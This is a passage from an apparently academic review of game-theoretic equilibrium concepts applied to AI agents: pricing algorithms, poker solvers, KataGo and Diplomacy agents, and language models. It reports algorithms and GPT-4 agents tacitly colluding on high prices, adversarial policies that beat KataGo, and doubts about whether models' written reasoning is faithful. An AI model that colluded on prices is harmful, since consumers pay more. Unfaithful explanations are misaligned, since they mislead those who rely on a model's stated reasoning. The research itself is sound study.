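However, the best strategy against each frozen rival earned 17.5 percent more on average than the strategy the seller had learned. Only 124 of the 2,048 sellers were playing a best response. Both sellers were doing so in only one of the 1,024 pairs, which was therefore the only pair to have reached a Nash equilibrium by this measure.

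#### What the response to a cut consists of

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also examined whether the rival's response worked like a punishment. When they forced one seller to raise its price to the monopoly level, the rival cut its price in 960 pairs, from about 1.78 to 1.51 on average. Epivent and Lambin had earlier found the same reaction to price increases. This weakens the argument based on small price cuts, because a rival can lower its price after any unexpected price, whether or not that price harmed it.

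Next they asked how much of the return to high prices was due to training. Two frozen strategies with one period of memory always lead from a given situation to the same next situation, so play must eventually settle on a price pair or a cycle. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso compared the trained pairs with pairs whose tables contained random numbers:

| | Trained pairs | Random tables |
|---|---|---|
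| Forced deviations followed by a return to the earlier prices | 99.2% | 70.4% |
| Average number of periods to return | 5.1 | 14.1 |
| Average number of separate resting points or cycles | 1.13 | 3.39 |
| Share of situations leading to the most common one | 99.3% | 77.5% |

Training made prices return faster and more reliably after a deviation. But a return is weak evidence of punishment, since even random tables usually produce one. In 914 of the trained pairs, every situation led back to the same prices, so prices would have returned there after any deviation.

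A control tested whether the trained sellers had enough memory to punish, using punishment strategies written by hand in a table of the same size. One strategy charged the competitive price for as long as the rival undercut. The other, a grim trigger, switched permanently to the competitive price after one cut and used its own previous price to keep track of the switch. Both worked, so the trained sellers had enough memory to punish. A trained seller facing a grim trigger that began by cooperating undercut it within four periods in 77 percent of cases and never regained the high price.

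Not all of these tests are equally informative. In the market with 60 buyers, Normann and colleagues used a trained algorithm that charges 4 if both sellers charged 4 or both charged 1 in the previous period, and otherwise charges 1. Two copies of it return to 4 from every situation and react to a price increase exactly as they do to a cut. They would therefore look suspicious on two of the audit's tests. Yet the strategy does deter undercutting. A seller that cuts to 3 earns 180 and then 30, instead of 120 twice, so the cut does not pay if

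120 + 120δ ≥ 180 + 30δ

which holds when the discount factor δ is at least 2/3. Normann and colleagues show that the pair is then a subgame perfect equilibrium. The best-response calculation is therefore the strongest evidence in the audit, because it directly measures whether undercutting pays.

#### Nash or self-confirming equilibrium?

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso suggest that self-confirming equilibrium naturally describes the outcome their sellers reached. Each seller's estimates fit what it observes at the current prices, and it never tries the deviations that would correct its other estimates. They offer this as an interpretation and do not prove it. The concept also has to be adapted somewhat, since a Q-learner stores values for prices and has no explicit beliefs about its rival.

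Self-confirming equilibrium rules out few prices. If a seller charging 1.78 believes that any price cut would make its rival charge the lowest price, 1.43, forever, it expects to gain 0.032 once and then lose about 0.118 in every later period, so it does not cut. Similar beliefs can support many other prices. As in the threat game, Nash equilibrium permits the same paths of play, so a log of high prices would fit either concept. Telling them apart requires calculating what undercutting would earn, and in this market the result favours self-confirming equilibrium.

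It is harder to explain why Calvano and colleagues found Nash equilibria in half of their sessions. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso believe the earlier check tested only single price changes, after which the seller went back to its learned strategy. This fits Calvano and colleagues' statement that they solved a system of linear equations, because the equations would be nonlinear if the seller could make the best choice in every later period. The training also differed, as the audit used a fixed 2 million steps and regularly restarted play from random prices. Five further pairs trained under the original rules still left an average gain of 10.4 percent from changing strategy, but that is too few pairs to estimate how often a Nash equilibrium occurs. Running the full calculation on the original 1,000 sessions would show how many of them reached one.

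#### New partners and finer price grids

Each pair's high prices depended on the two sellers having trained together. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched sellers from different pairs with learning switched off, the price measure fell from 0.67 to 0.13. Calvano and colleagues had earlier rematched sellers with learning switched on. The profit gain dropped from 85 to about 20 percent, then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original training time. The rematched sellers were like stag hunters from populations with different conventions. Forecasters should not assume that a seller from a high-priced pair will keep prices high with a new partner, at least until the two have had time to learn.

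Finer price grids leave more situations untested. With training held at 2 million steps, the audit's price measure fell from 0.64 with 15 prices to 0.23 with 200. Calvano and colleagues found a smaller decline, to a profit gain of 70 percent with 100 prices, although their profit measure is not directly comparable with the audit's price measure. Klein's *Autonomous algorithmic collusion* found that, when sellers take turns setting prices, Q-learners converged to collusive equilibria if there were few prices and increasingly to uneven price cycles as the number of prices grew.

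This may be why the clearest case for subgame perfection comes from a very small game. The algorithm that Normann and colleagues used needs only 216 table entries, because there are just six prices. They took it from Werner's *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025), where the most successful algorithms learned this kind of strategy. That finding doesn't justify expecting the same of every trained seller.

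### How sellers fail to learn that undercutting pays

A seller can become stuck at a high price without any punishment. *Learning to Charge More* (Chica, Guo and Lerman, 2026) proves this for Q-learners that explore for a limited time and then always choose the price with the highest estimated value. Suppose all estimated values start at zero and all profits are positive. If both sellers happen to charge the same high price throughout exploration, its estimated value becomes positive while those of other prices stay at zero. Both sellers then keep choosing the high price and never learn that undercutting would be more profitable.

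Chica and colleagues use this sequence to show that the probability of getting stuck is above zero, but the lower bound it gives can be tiny. With 15 prices, two sellers starting from all-zero tables have a 1 in 225 chance of choosing any given pair of prices, and the sequence requires the same pair in every period of exploration. The real probability may be much higher, because other sequences can have the same result. The argument applies equally to the competitive price, so it can't be used to predict which price the sellers will end up charging.

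Chica and colleagues link this outcome to self-confirming equilibrium. Whether it is also a Nash equilibrium depends on the rest of the table. Always charging the high price, which they call naive collusion, is a Nash equilibrium only if that price is already an equilibrium of the single-period game. If the table instead encodes a grim trigger, which produces the same prices, the strategies are subgame perfect when the sellers are patient enough.

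Learning can also lead to high prices while exploration continues. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, studied algorithms that settle on high prices even though these are dominated strategies. The mechanism, which they call spontaneous coupling, does not involve punishment. Each seller's profit depends on both prices, so the sellers' errors in valuing those prices become correlated. When exploration is infrequent, these errors persist and keep bringing both sellers back to high prices. The result supports neither Nash equilibrium nor rationalizability, since both rule out strictly dominated actions.

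High prices tend to disappear when sellers learn more about alternative prices. Asker and colleagues found that prices fell to the competitive level when short-sighted sellers also updated the values of prices they had not charged, using the profits those prices would have earned. According to the review *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), Q-learners that explore enough do not collude. Xu and Zhao (2024) prove in *On Mechanism Underlying Algorithmic Collusion* that only strict Nash equilibria are stochastically stable in a class of symmetric games that includes price competition. Stochastically stable outcomes are, roughly, those where play would spend almost all its time in the very long run if random experiments were rare but never stopped. Xu and Zhao therefore attribute high prices to insufficient learning. If so, Nash equilibrium may predict prices well for sellers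 that keep experimenting for long enough, but poorly for sellers whose developers stop training earlier.

### Sellers that use neural networks

Q-learning updates one table entry at a time, so it needs hundreds of thousands of periods to learn. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) studied a faster method, soft actor-critic, in the same market. One neural network estimates the value of each price, another chooses the price, and each observation also changes the estimates for similar prices. The sellers can charge any price in a range, and the method keeps them exploring throughout training.

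After 50,000 periods, the average profit gain across 100 runs was about 30 percent, with individual runs between 10 and 60 percent. Frick froze the networks and forced each seller to make a one-period price cut. The cut was unprofitable in 36 percent of cases. When it was profitable, the gain was typically only hundredths of a percent.

Frick describes the high prices in those 36 percent as mutual best responses, but the test does not establish this. In the audit of Q-learners, 92 percent of pairs passed a similar test, but only one pair was in equilibrium. Frick also tried other deviations. A price cut repeated for five periods was still unprofitable in 83 percent of the cases that had passed, and on average no other one-period price did better. These results make an approximate Nash equilibrium more plausible, but a seller that adjusted its price to each response might still gain.

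The share of price cuts that are unprofitable is also a poor measure of collusion. It was 41 percent after 10,000 periods, when prices were still close to the competitive level. At the competitive price, a cut is unprofitable even if rivals do not punish it, so some sellers may pass this test only because their prices are low.

In one run that Frick examined in detail, the response did depend on the size of the deviation. Prices returned to the high level after small deviations, but moved to a second resting point near the competitive price after larger ones. This is closer to a punishment than the uniform response in most of the audited pairs. By contrast, another neural-network method, proximal policy optimisation, reached profit gains above 80 percent in about 5,000 periods by charging high prices unconditionally. A rival could undercut such a seller without retaliation, so this outcome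 is not a Nash equilibrium.

### Language models as sellers

Language models can set prices without being trained in the market. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) instructed models to maximise profit and let them compete. The agents, which ran mainly on GPT-4, quickly reached prices above the competitive level. Small changes in the wording of the instructions substantially affected how high prices went, even though the wording did not change the profit each seller would earn at any given set of prices. A solution concept that uses only the payoffs cannot predict this difference, though it may permit both outcomes.

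Unlike Q-learners, these agents write down their plans, so Fish and colleagues could look for reasons in the plans as well as the prices. They combined this with an analysis of the agents' off-path behaviour and identified concern about price wars as one cause of the high prices.

Such a concern is a belief about what would happen after a price cut. The agents may be right, in which case high prices could be a Nash equilibrium. Or they may have picked up the belief from their training text and never tested it against this rival, which would fit self-confirming equilibrium. Even an honest explanation from an agent could not distinguish the two cases, because the agent can sincerely fear a price war that its rival would never start. An experimenter would have to force a price cut and calculate whether it was profitable, as with Q-learners.

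It is also uncertain whether the written reasons cause the prices. Fish and colleagues cite a study of unfaithful explanations in chain-of-thought prompting, where a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. One check is to change the stated concern while keeping the market history the same. If prices do not move, the explanation probably had little effect on them.

### When the algorithm is the strategy

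So far we have taken each seller's algorithm as fixed and asked whether its prices are a best response, but firms also choose their algorithms. Den Boer and colleagues call this choice a meta-game, in which a strategy is an entire algorithm and the payoff is what it earns against the rival's algorithm, including during learning. Two algorithms can reach prices from which neither would gain by deviating, even though one of the firms would have earned more with a different algorithm.

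In the journal version of *Artificial Collusion*, den Boer and colleagues report that the first alternative pricing rule outperformed Q-learning, so the pair of Q-learners was not a Nash equilibrium of the meta-game they considered. They add that the experiments require competitors to use the same algorithm and settings, and to start at the same time, which suggests an explicit agreement. Frick replies that Q-learning can be a stable choice if firms are patient or the algorithms learn quickly enough.

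Normann and colleagues assigned 100 participants to each of three versions of the market with 60 buyers. One group set its own prices, another could hand over all pricing to the trained algorithm, and the third could see the algorithm's recommendations and override them. The game continued with probability 0.95 after each period, so two firms that both handed over pricing would have been in equilibrium at the price of 4. Between 45 and 86 percent of participants adopted the algorithm, depending on the version and round of the experiment. Adoption fell with experience as participants undercut the algorithm's prices or overrode its advice. By the last of five repeated games, prices were lower in both groups with access to the algorithm than in the group without it. Even a subgame perfect equilibrium between two algorithms was therefore a poor forecast when people could choose whether to use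 them.

#### High prices without threats

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) shows that two sellers can choose algorithms that lead to high prices even if neither algorithm contains a threat. One seller installs a no-regret learning algorithm, and the other then chooses a pricing strategy that does well against it.

For example, suppose one buyer arrives in each period, pays up to $10 and buys from the cheaper seller. Production costs nothing. Seller A uses a no-regret algorithm. Seller B charges $10 with probability 0.51 and $5 with probability 0.49, whatever A does. If A always charges $4.99, it sells every time and earns $4.99 per period. If it always charges $9.99, it sells only when B charges $10, but earns about $5.09 per period on average. A's algorithm therefore learns to charge $9.99. B then sells whenever it charges $5 and earns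 $2.45 per period on average, while the buyer pays an average of about $7.54. Ordinary price competition would have driven both prices close to zero.

B's prices never depend on what A did, so B is not punishing A. A has not failed to optimise either, because no fixed price would earn it more. B could earn more for a while by always charging $9.98, but A's algorithm would learn to undercut that price too. B earns more over time by setting prices that make it profitable for A to keep its own price high.

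Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that prices end up near the monopoly level whichever no-regret algorithm the first seller uses, as long as the second earns at least as much as it would by pricing at random. They also construct a pair of strategies without threats that is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which both sellers choose algorithms. This supports applying Nash equilibrium to the choice of algorithm rather than to prices. The prices in the example are not in equilibrium, because B could gain in a single period by undercutting A.

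The result depends on B having regret. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) gives an example in which both sellers have vanishing external regret and prices are still above the competitive level. This cannot happen if both sellers have vanishing calibrated regret, which is a stricter measure. A forecaster who knows only that one firm uses a no-regret algorithm therefore cannot predict competitive prices. The prediction also depends on whether the other firm chose its strategy after learning which algorithm it would face.

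## Experiments with agents trained to play poker, Go and other games

The case for Nash equilibrium is strongest in two-player zero-sum games, such as two-player poker, where one player's gain is the other's loss. In these games, every equilibrium strategy guarantees a player a certain average payoff, called the value of the game, whatever the opponent does. Any equilibrium strategy for one player also forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy for the other, so the players, unlike the stag hunters, don't need matching expectations.

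This gives developers a good reason to aim for an equilibrium strategy, but it does not show that training produces one. An experimenter can check this by measuring how much an opponent could gain against the trained strategy.

### Exploitability

The exploitability of a strategy is how much a best-responding opponent could gain against it beyond the value of the game. If *v* is the value of the game to Player 1, the exploitability of Player 2's strategy *s*₂ is

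max over *s*₁ of *u*₁(*s*₁, *s*₂) − *v*

An equilibrium strategy has zero exploitability. If the two players' strategies have exploitabilities *e*₁ and *e*₂, neither player can gain more than *e*₁ + *e*₂ by deviating, so two strategies with low exploitability form an approximate Nash equilibrium.

*Observable Perfect Equilibrium* (Ganzfried, 2022) analyses a poker game small enough to solve by hand. Each player puts $0.50 into the pot. Player 1 receives a winning or a losing hand with equal probability, then checks (bets nothing), bets $1 or bets $2. Player 2 sees the bet but not the hand, and either folds or calls (matches the bet). In equilibrium, Player 1 always bets $2 with a winning hand. With a losing hand, it bets $2 two-thirds of the time and otherwise checks. Player 2 calls a $2 bet one-third of the time. Player 1 then earns about $1.17 on average with a winning hand and loses $0.50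 on average with a losing one, so the value of the game to Player 1 is about $0.33.

Suppose that Player 2 instead calls $2 bets half the time. Player 1 should then bet $2 only with a winning hand. It earns $1.50 with a winning hand and still loses $0.50 with a losing one, for an average of $0.50. The exploitability of Player 2's strategy is therefore about $0.17.

Calculating a strategy's exploitability exactly requires going through the whole game tree, which is impossible in large games. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) instead trained an opponent against the fixed strategy, using search and reinforcement learning. In small games, their estimates converged to the exact exploitability. In large games, the result is only a lower bound, because a better opponent might win by more.

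How exploitable an agent appears can depend heavily on how its opponent was trained. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes DORA, an agent trained by self-play, or playing against copies of itself. In a two-player version of the board game Diplomacy, DORA scored 78 percent against top human players after a statistical correction for luck. One opponent trained specifically to exploit DORA beat it 77 percent of the time, and another, trained with a different method, beat it 90.5 percent of the time. Testing only the first method would have underestimated DORA's exploitability. DORA was thus superhuman but far from equilibrium, at least when an opponent could practise against it.

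### Counterfactual regret minimisation

Many poker programs use counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), which Zinkevich and colleagues introduced in 2007. It applies regret matching separately at every information set:

1. Both players start with arbitrary strategies, such as choosing every action equally often.
2. At each information set, the algorithm calculates what each action would have earned, given the current strategies everywhere else.
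3. It weights the results by the probability that chance and the opponent would bring play there if the player itself tried to get there. This is the "counterfactual" part.
4. It adds the weighted difference between each action's payoff and the current strategy's payoff to that action's regret.
5. Each player then chooses actions in proportion to their positive regrets, and the algorithm repeats the process.

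A player's regret for the whole game is at most the sum of its positive regrets at the separate information sets. If all of these regrets become small on average, the overall regret does too, and in a two-player zero-sum game the players' average strategies then approach a Nash equilibrium.

Unlike the policy gradient formula, CFR does not reduce the weight of a situation because the player's own strategy avoids it. But the weight still vanishes if the opponent avoids it. In the small poker game, let *b*_W and *b*_L be the probabilities that Player 1 bets $1 with a winning and a losing hand. In each round, the regret for calling a $1 bet rises relative to the regret for folding by

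*b*_L − *b*_W/2

As Player 1 learns not to bet $1, both probabilities approach zero and Player 2 has almost nothing left to learn from. CFR ensures that Player 2's average strategy will not make a $1 bet profitable, but doesn't otherwise determine how often Player 2 calls one.

Programs for full-scale poker also depart from the theory. Ganzfried explains that they typically solve a simplified game, often with fewer bet sizes, and then recalculate in finer detail the part of the game they have reached. Programs built this way have beaten top professionals, but neither step guarantees an equilibrium of the full game. Opponents can also make bets that the simplified game left out, so how a program responds to unexpected bets matters in practice.

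### Weak play after an opponent's mistake

A strategy with zero exploitability has to prevent the opponent from profiting by deviating, but it doesn't have to take full advantage of the opponent's mistakes. Suppose the opponent blunders in an even position, making it worth $10 to the player using an equilibrium strategy. That strategy may give back the entire $10, because the opponent still gains nothing from the blunder.

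Player 2's response to a $1 bet has the same problem. In equilibrium Player 1 never makes this bet, and Ganzfried shows that Player 2 can call it with any probability from 1/2 to 2/3. Calling less often would make it a profitable bluff, while calling more often would make it profitable with a winning hand. Within that range, the choice determines which of Player 1's mistakes are costly:

| Probability of calling a $1 bet | Cost to Player 1 of betting $1 with a winning hand | Cost to Player 1 of betting $1 with a losing hand |
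|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | $0.17 | $0 |
| 5/9 | $0.11 | $0.11 |
| 2/3 | $0 | $0.33 |

All three strategies have zero exploitability, so this measure cannot be used to choose between them. Subgame perfection doesn't help either. Player 2 does not know which hand it faces, so no subgame begins at its decision.

#### Computing equilibria with mistakes

Farina and Gatti (2016), in *Extensive-Form Perfect Equilibrium Computation in Two-Player Games*, showed how to compute trembling-hand perfect equilibria efficiently in zero-sum games. They represent a strategy by the probability *r*(*q*) that a player's own choices will follow each possible sequence of actions *q*. They then require, for every action *a* that can follow *q*,

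*r*(*qa*) ≥ ε *r*(*q*)

In the perturbed game, the player must choose every available action with probability at least ε. These constraints are linear, so a computer can find the equilibrium by linear programming. The trembling-hand equilibrium is the limit of these equilibria as ε shrinks to zero.

ε may have to be extremely small before the solution reveals the limit. In 2018, Farina, Gatti and Sandholm developed a general method that solves a manageable number of ordinary linear programs without such tiny coefficients, according to *Last-iterate Convergence to Trembling-hand Perfect Equilibria* (2022). *Trembling-Hand Perfection and Correlation in Sequential Games* (2020) describes iterative methods by Kroer, Farina and Sandholm that compute approximate refinements using online optimisation.

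The outcome depends on whose mistakes a player takes into account. *Polynomial-Time Computation of Extensive-Form Proper Equilibria in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Ganzfried, 2026) gives an example in which a player can stop and receive 1, or continue and then choose between 1 and 0. A player who expects to make a mistake at the second choice with probability *q* values continuing at 1 − *q*, so it stops. Quasi-perfect equilibrium assumes that players ignore their own future mistakes, so continuing is just as good as stopping.

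Q-learning estimates the value of the next situation as if the agent will take its best action there, so its estimates leave out the rewards lost to future exploration. Methods that learn from the returns of the agent's actual play include those losses. A forecaster who uses trembles to model exploration should therefore check which kind of method trained the agent.

#### Observable perfect equilibrium

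Trembling-hand perfection does not determine how often Player 2 should call the $1 bet, because the answer depends on the relative sizes of the trembles. Suppose Player 1 mistakenly bets $1 twice as often with a winning hand as with a losing one. A $1 bet then comes from a winning hand two-thirds of the time, and Player 2 loses $0.50 on average whether it calls or folds. Every calling probability from 1/2 to 2/3 is therefore compatible with trembling-hand perfection. If a solver imposes the same minimum probability on every action, the calling probability approaches 2/3 as that minimum shrinks to zero. At 2/3, Player 1 loses nothing by betting $1 with a winning hand.

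Ganzfried proposes observable perfect equilibrium, in which a player assumes only the mistakes it has evidence for. After seeing a $1 bet, Player 2 assumes that Player 1 had to make this bet with some small total probability but otherwise played as well as possible. Player 1 would then have bet $1 with whichever hand made the bet less costly. If *c* is the probability that Player 2 calls, Player 1's cost of betting is 2/3 − *c* with a winning hand and 2*c* − 1 with a losing one. Player 2 does best by maximising the smaller of these costs, which means calling with probability *c* = 5/9, where the two are equal.

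The $1 bet now costs Player 1 $0.11 whatever hand it has. But Player 2's response is still cautious. If Player 2 knew that Player 1 made $1 bets only as bluffs, it should always call. Ganzfried recommends using such information whenever it is available.

Observable perfect equilibrium is suited to predicting the behaviour of programs that recalculate their strategy after each move. A policy that is fixed after training will instead answer a $1 bet with whatever response training produced.

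### The attacks on KataGo

KataGo is an open-source program that learned Go through self-play and plays it far better than any human. Its neural network proposes moves and estimates the probability of winning, and KataGo uses these outputs to guide its search through possible continuations. The number of "visits" measures how much it searches before each move.

Timbers and colleagues had already trained an opponent that beat a version of AlphaZero, another self-play program. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo at much higher levels of search. They trained an adversary against a frozen copy of KataGo, called the victim. The adversary learned only from its own moves, so it learned to beat the victim rather than imitate it. When the adversary searched ahead, it used the victim's network to predict the victim's replies. It first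 played early, weak versions of KataGo, then stronger ones as it improved.

The first adversary beat KataGo in 99.9 percent of games when KataGo did not search. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules in use. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that prevented these early passes, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against the protected version.

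The researchers repeated the training against the protected version of KataGo and found a very different weakness. The new adversary led KataGo to form a large circular group of stones, then captured it. KataGo often estimated its chance of winning at over 99 percent until just before the capture. The adversary won 97 percent of games against the unprotected KataGo at 4,096 visits, already a superhuman level, and 72 percent of 50 games at 10 million visits. Training the adversary took about 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

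The adversary still lost to amateurs, so it had not become a strong Go player. A human expert who studied its games learned the attack and won more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. The weakness was therefore not limited to an exact sequence of moves that only a computer could find.

#### Later defences

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began training it on positions from the circular attack. This nearly eliminated the original adversary's wins. But after more training, the adversary won 47 percent of games against an updated network at 4,096 visits.

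Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence on later networks and tried two others. In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary to beat the victim and training the victim to resist it. In the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from local patterns, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board more directly. New adversaries beat all three defences:

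| Defence | Victim's visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Positions from known attacks, May 2024 network | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, final adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder. The adversary that won 81 percent of games at 512 visits won only 4 percent at 4,096. Each defended victim in the nine-round experiment also learned to beat the adversary it had trained against, given a modest amount of search. These victims still failed against new variants of the same attack, even though the variants differ in ways that hardly matter to a human player.

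#### Which concept describes KataGo?

If players alternate colours, an equilibrium strategy wins at least half its games on average against any opponent. KataGo won about 3 percent against the adversary at 4,096 visits, so two copies of it were not close to a Nash equilibrium. Its strategy could not be part of a subgame perfect equilibrium either. KataGo was strong in the positions that self-play reached but not in those the adversary created, and neither concept described its whole policy.

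This result is consistent with the theorems about self-play, which concern idealised learning procedures. Those theorems often give guarantees only for average strategies or assume that the learner visits every situation infinitely often. Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, so KataGo could visit only a tiny fraction of them.

Self-confirming equilibrium describes KataGo better, though only approximately. KataGo's estimates were accurate in ordinary games, where its copies did not exploit circular groups, but badly wrong in positions that those games rarely produced. Tseng and colleagues suspect that playing only against an identical opponent discouraged exploration. Their transformer experiment makes it unlikely that the convolutional network alone caused these errors.

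Self-confirming equilibrium only partly explains how the defences performed. It implies that experience corrects beliefs about situations that arise in play, and the victims did learn to resist the attacks they encountered. But it treats situations as separate, whereas a neural network must generalise from one position to another. Even after many examples of circular groups, the victims misjudged new ones. Predicting their behaviour requires knowing which positions the network treats as similar, and none of the equilibrium concepts specify this.

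### Diplomacy and play with outsiders

With more than two players, even an exact equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees a good result. Diplomacy is a useful test because its seven players compete for territory but usually need temporary allies to make progress. In the "no-press" version, players cannot talk and can signal only through their moves. All players issue orders to their units at the same time, and one unit can support another's attack only if their orders match exactly. Two allies can therefore have several equally good plans, each of which fails if only one ally follows it.

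Bakhtin and colleagues also trained DORA on the seven-player game, without any human data. They then placed one agent in a game with six copies of another. If all agents were equally good, the single agent would score one-seventh, or about 14.3 percent. SearchBot is an earlier agent that learned partly from human games, and HumanDNVI-NPU started from human games and then trained through self-play. The single agents' scores were:

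| Single agent | Against six SearchBots | Against six DORAs | Against six HumanDNVI-NPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SearchBot | – | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| DORA | 11.0% | – | 2.2% |
| HumanDNVI-NPU | 36.3% | 3.2% | – |

SearchBot scored very poorly against six DORAs, but DORA also scored below average against six SearchBots. A ranking from strongest to weakest cannot explain this, because each agent's score depends on how the other six play. Even two DORAs from separate training runs did badly when one copy of either played six copies of the other, scoring 7.5 and 3.2 percent. The two runs had the same training method and payoffs and differed only in the random numbers used.

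Bakhtin and colleagues take these results as evidence that the runs reached different equilibria. The low scores of outsiders fit this interpretation, but the experiment tried only a few alternative strategies, and the algorithm is not guaranteed to reach a Nash equilibrium with seven players. The populations may instead have settled on conventions that a well-trained opponent could exploit. Under either interpretation, good results among familiar partners do not predict results among strangers, as was also true of the rematched pricing algorithms.

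This problem does not arise in every game with more than two players. Similar methods have produced superhuman agents for six-player poker, where players have much less need to cooperate. The forecast is least reliable in games where players need shared conventions to succeed.

#### Adding human conventions

To build an agent that could play with people, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, combined self-play with a model of human moves. Their agent, Diplodocus, modelled players as maximising their expected score minus a penalty for departing from this human model. In the long run, the probability of an action *a* is then proportional to

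τ(*a*) e^(*Q*(*a*)/λ)

where τ(*a*) is the probability that the human model gives to the action, *Q*(*a*) is its expected score, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If τ were the same for every action, this would be the standard form of quantal response, in which players choose better actions more often but not always.

Suppose that humans choose one order 90 percent of the time and another 10 percent of the time, but the rarer order has an expected score 0.02 higher. With λ at 0.1, the model chooses the better order 12 percent of the time. With λ at 0.01 it does so 45 percent of the time, and with λ at 0.0001 it almost always does. Diplodocus modelled the other players using a range of λ values, but mostly used a very low value to choose its own moves. It therefore predicted that others would play somewhat like humans, and chose nearly the best response to that prediction.

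Bakhtin and colleagues tested the agents in 200 games, each with one agent and six anonymous human players. One version of Diplodocus had an average score of 27 percent and ranked first among the 43 participants with at least five games. DORA averaged 13 percent and ranked 32nd. An agent trained as an approximate best response to the human model alone averaged 23 percent, but the margins of error were too wide to separate it clearly from Diplodocus.

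In a separate comparison, self-play without a penalty for departing from human play made agents steadily worse at predicting human moves, even when their training had started from human games. Diplodocus, which trained with the penalty, improved its score and still predicted human moves well. The payoffs were the same in both cases, so predicting how people would play required data about people.

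## Experiments with language model agents

Before a language model plays a game, developers train it to predict text, most of it written by people (pretraining), and then tune it to give the answers they prefer. A user describes the game in a prompt, and the model may write out its reasoning before it chooses. In most experiments, the model has never trained on the game itself.

Nash and self-confirming equilibrium both require players to have some correct beliefs. Repeated play can produce those beliefs, but a language model that meets an opponent only once has no chance to correct its beliefs, so the usual reasons to expect an equilibrium don't apply. Behavioural game theory has concepts with weaker requirements. Level-k reasoning and the cognitive hierarchy allow players to be wrong about one another, and quantal response allows them to choose imperfectly.

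### Level-k reasoning and the cognitive hierarchy

In a level-k model, a level-0 player does not reason about others at all. The analyst decides how it behaves, often by assuming that it picks at random. A level-1 player best responds to level 0, a level-2 player best responds to level 1, and so on:

*a*ₖ = BR(*a*ₖ₋₁)

Here *a*ₖ is the action of a level-k player and BR is the best response. The standard illustration is the beauty contest, in which each player names a number from 0 to 100 and the player closest to two-thirds of the average wins. Random guesses average 50, so a level-1 player guesses 33.3 and a level-2 player guesses 22.2. In the Nash equilibrium everyone guesses 0, but people's first guesses averaged about 37 in an experiment by Nagel that *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) uses as a benchmark.

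In a cognitive hierarchy, a level-*k* player best responds to a mixture of all lower levels. Researchers usually assume that a share τᵏe^(−τ)/*k*! of players is at level *k*, where τ is the average level. With τ = 1.5, 22 percent of players are at level 0 and 33 percent at level 1. A level-2 player then thinks that 40 percent of its opponents are at level 0 and 60 percent at level 1.

Suppose level-0 players in the threat game choose every action with probability 1/2. A level-1 Threatener expects Target to give in half the time, so a threat is worth 2 to it if it plans to drop the threat after a refusal, and it threatens. A level-2 Target expects a level-1 Threatener, so it refuses. When these two meet, Threatener threatens, Target refuses and Threatener drops the threat, which cannot happen in any Nash equilibrium of this game. A level-3 Threatener foresees the refusal and makes no threat.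 No player above level 0 carries out a threat.

The forecast depends on what the analyst assumes about level 0. If the level-0 Threatener always carries out its threats, as blackmailers in fiction often do, a level-1 Target gives in.

### Quantal response in the threat game

Under logit quantal response, the most common version, a player chooses action *a* with probability

e^(λ*u*(*a*)) / Σ e^(λ*u*(*b*))

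where *u*(*a*) is the expected payoff of *a* and the sum runs over all available actions *b*. The number λ is the player's precision. At λ = 0 the player chooses at random, and as λ grows it approaches a best response. In a quantal response equilibrium, players calculate these expected payoffs from one another's actual probabilities, so they make mistakes but are right about how often others make them.

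With λ = 1, one can solve the threat game from the end. After a refusal, Threatener compares −2 with −1 and carries out the threat with probability

e⁻² / (e⁻² + e⁻¹) = 0.27

Refusing is then worth −2.7 to Target and giving in is worth −5, so Target refuses with probability 0.91. A threat is worth 0.09 × 5 − 0.91 × 1.27, or about −0.70, so Threatener makes one with probability 0.33. Threatener makes and carries out a threat in about 8 percent of plays.

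| Precision λ | Threatener threatens | Target refuses a threat | Threatener carries out a refused threat | Plays with a carried-out threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 12.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.38 | 14.8% |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.91 | 0.27 | 8.1% |
| 3 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.2% |

Players with low precision carry out more threats than players who choose at random, because Target still gives in often enough to make threatening worthwhile. At high precision, play approaches the subgame perfect equilibrium.

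This concept gives every ending some probability, so Selten's measure cannot score it, and the analyst has to compare the predicted probabilities with observed frequencies. The analyst also has to fix λ beforehand, using other games. The payoffs in those games must be on the same scale, because multiplying all payoffs by ten has the same effect as multiplying λ by ten.

Language models choose words by a similar formula. The model gives each possible next token (a word or part of one) a score, and the token's probability is proportional to e^(score/*T*), where *T* is a setting called temperature. The scores need not follow the game's payoffs, though, so a lower temperature makes a model's choices more consistent but not necessarily better. In Teo's beauty contests, a higher temperature spread a model's guesses around one typical value, whereas people's guesses clustered around several values.

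### How many steps do models reason?

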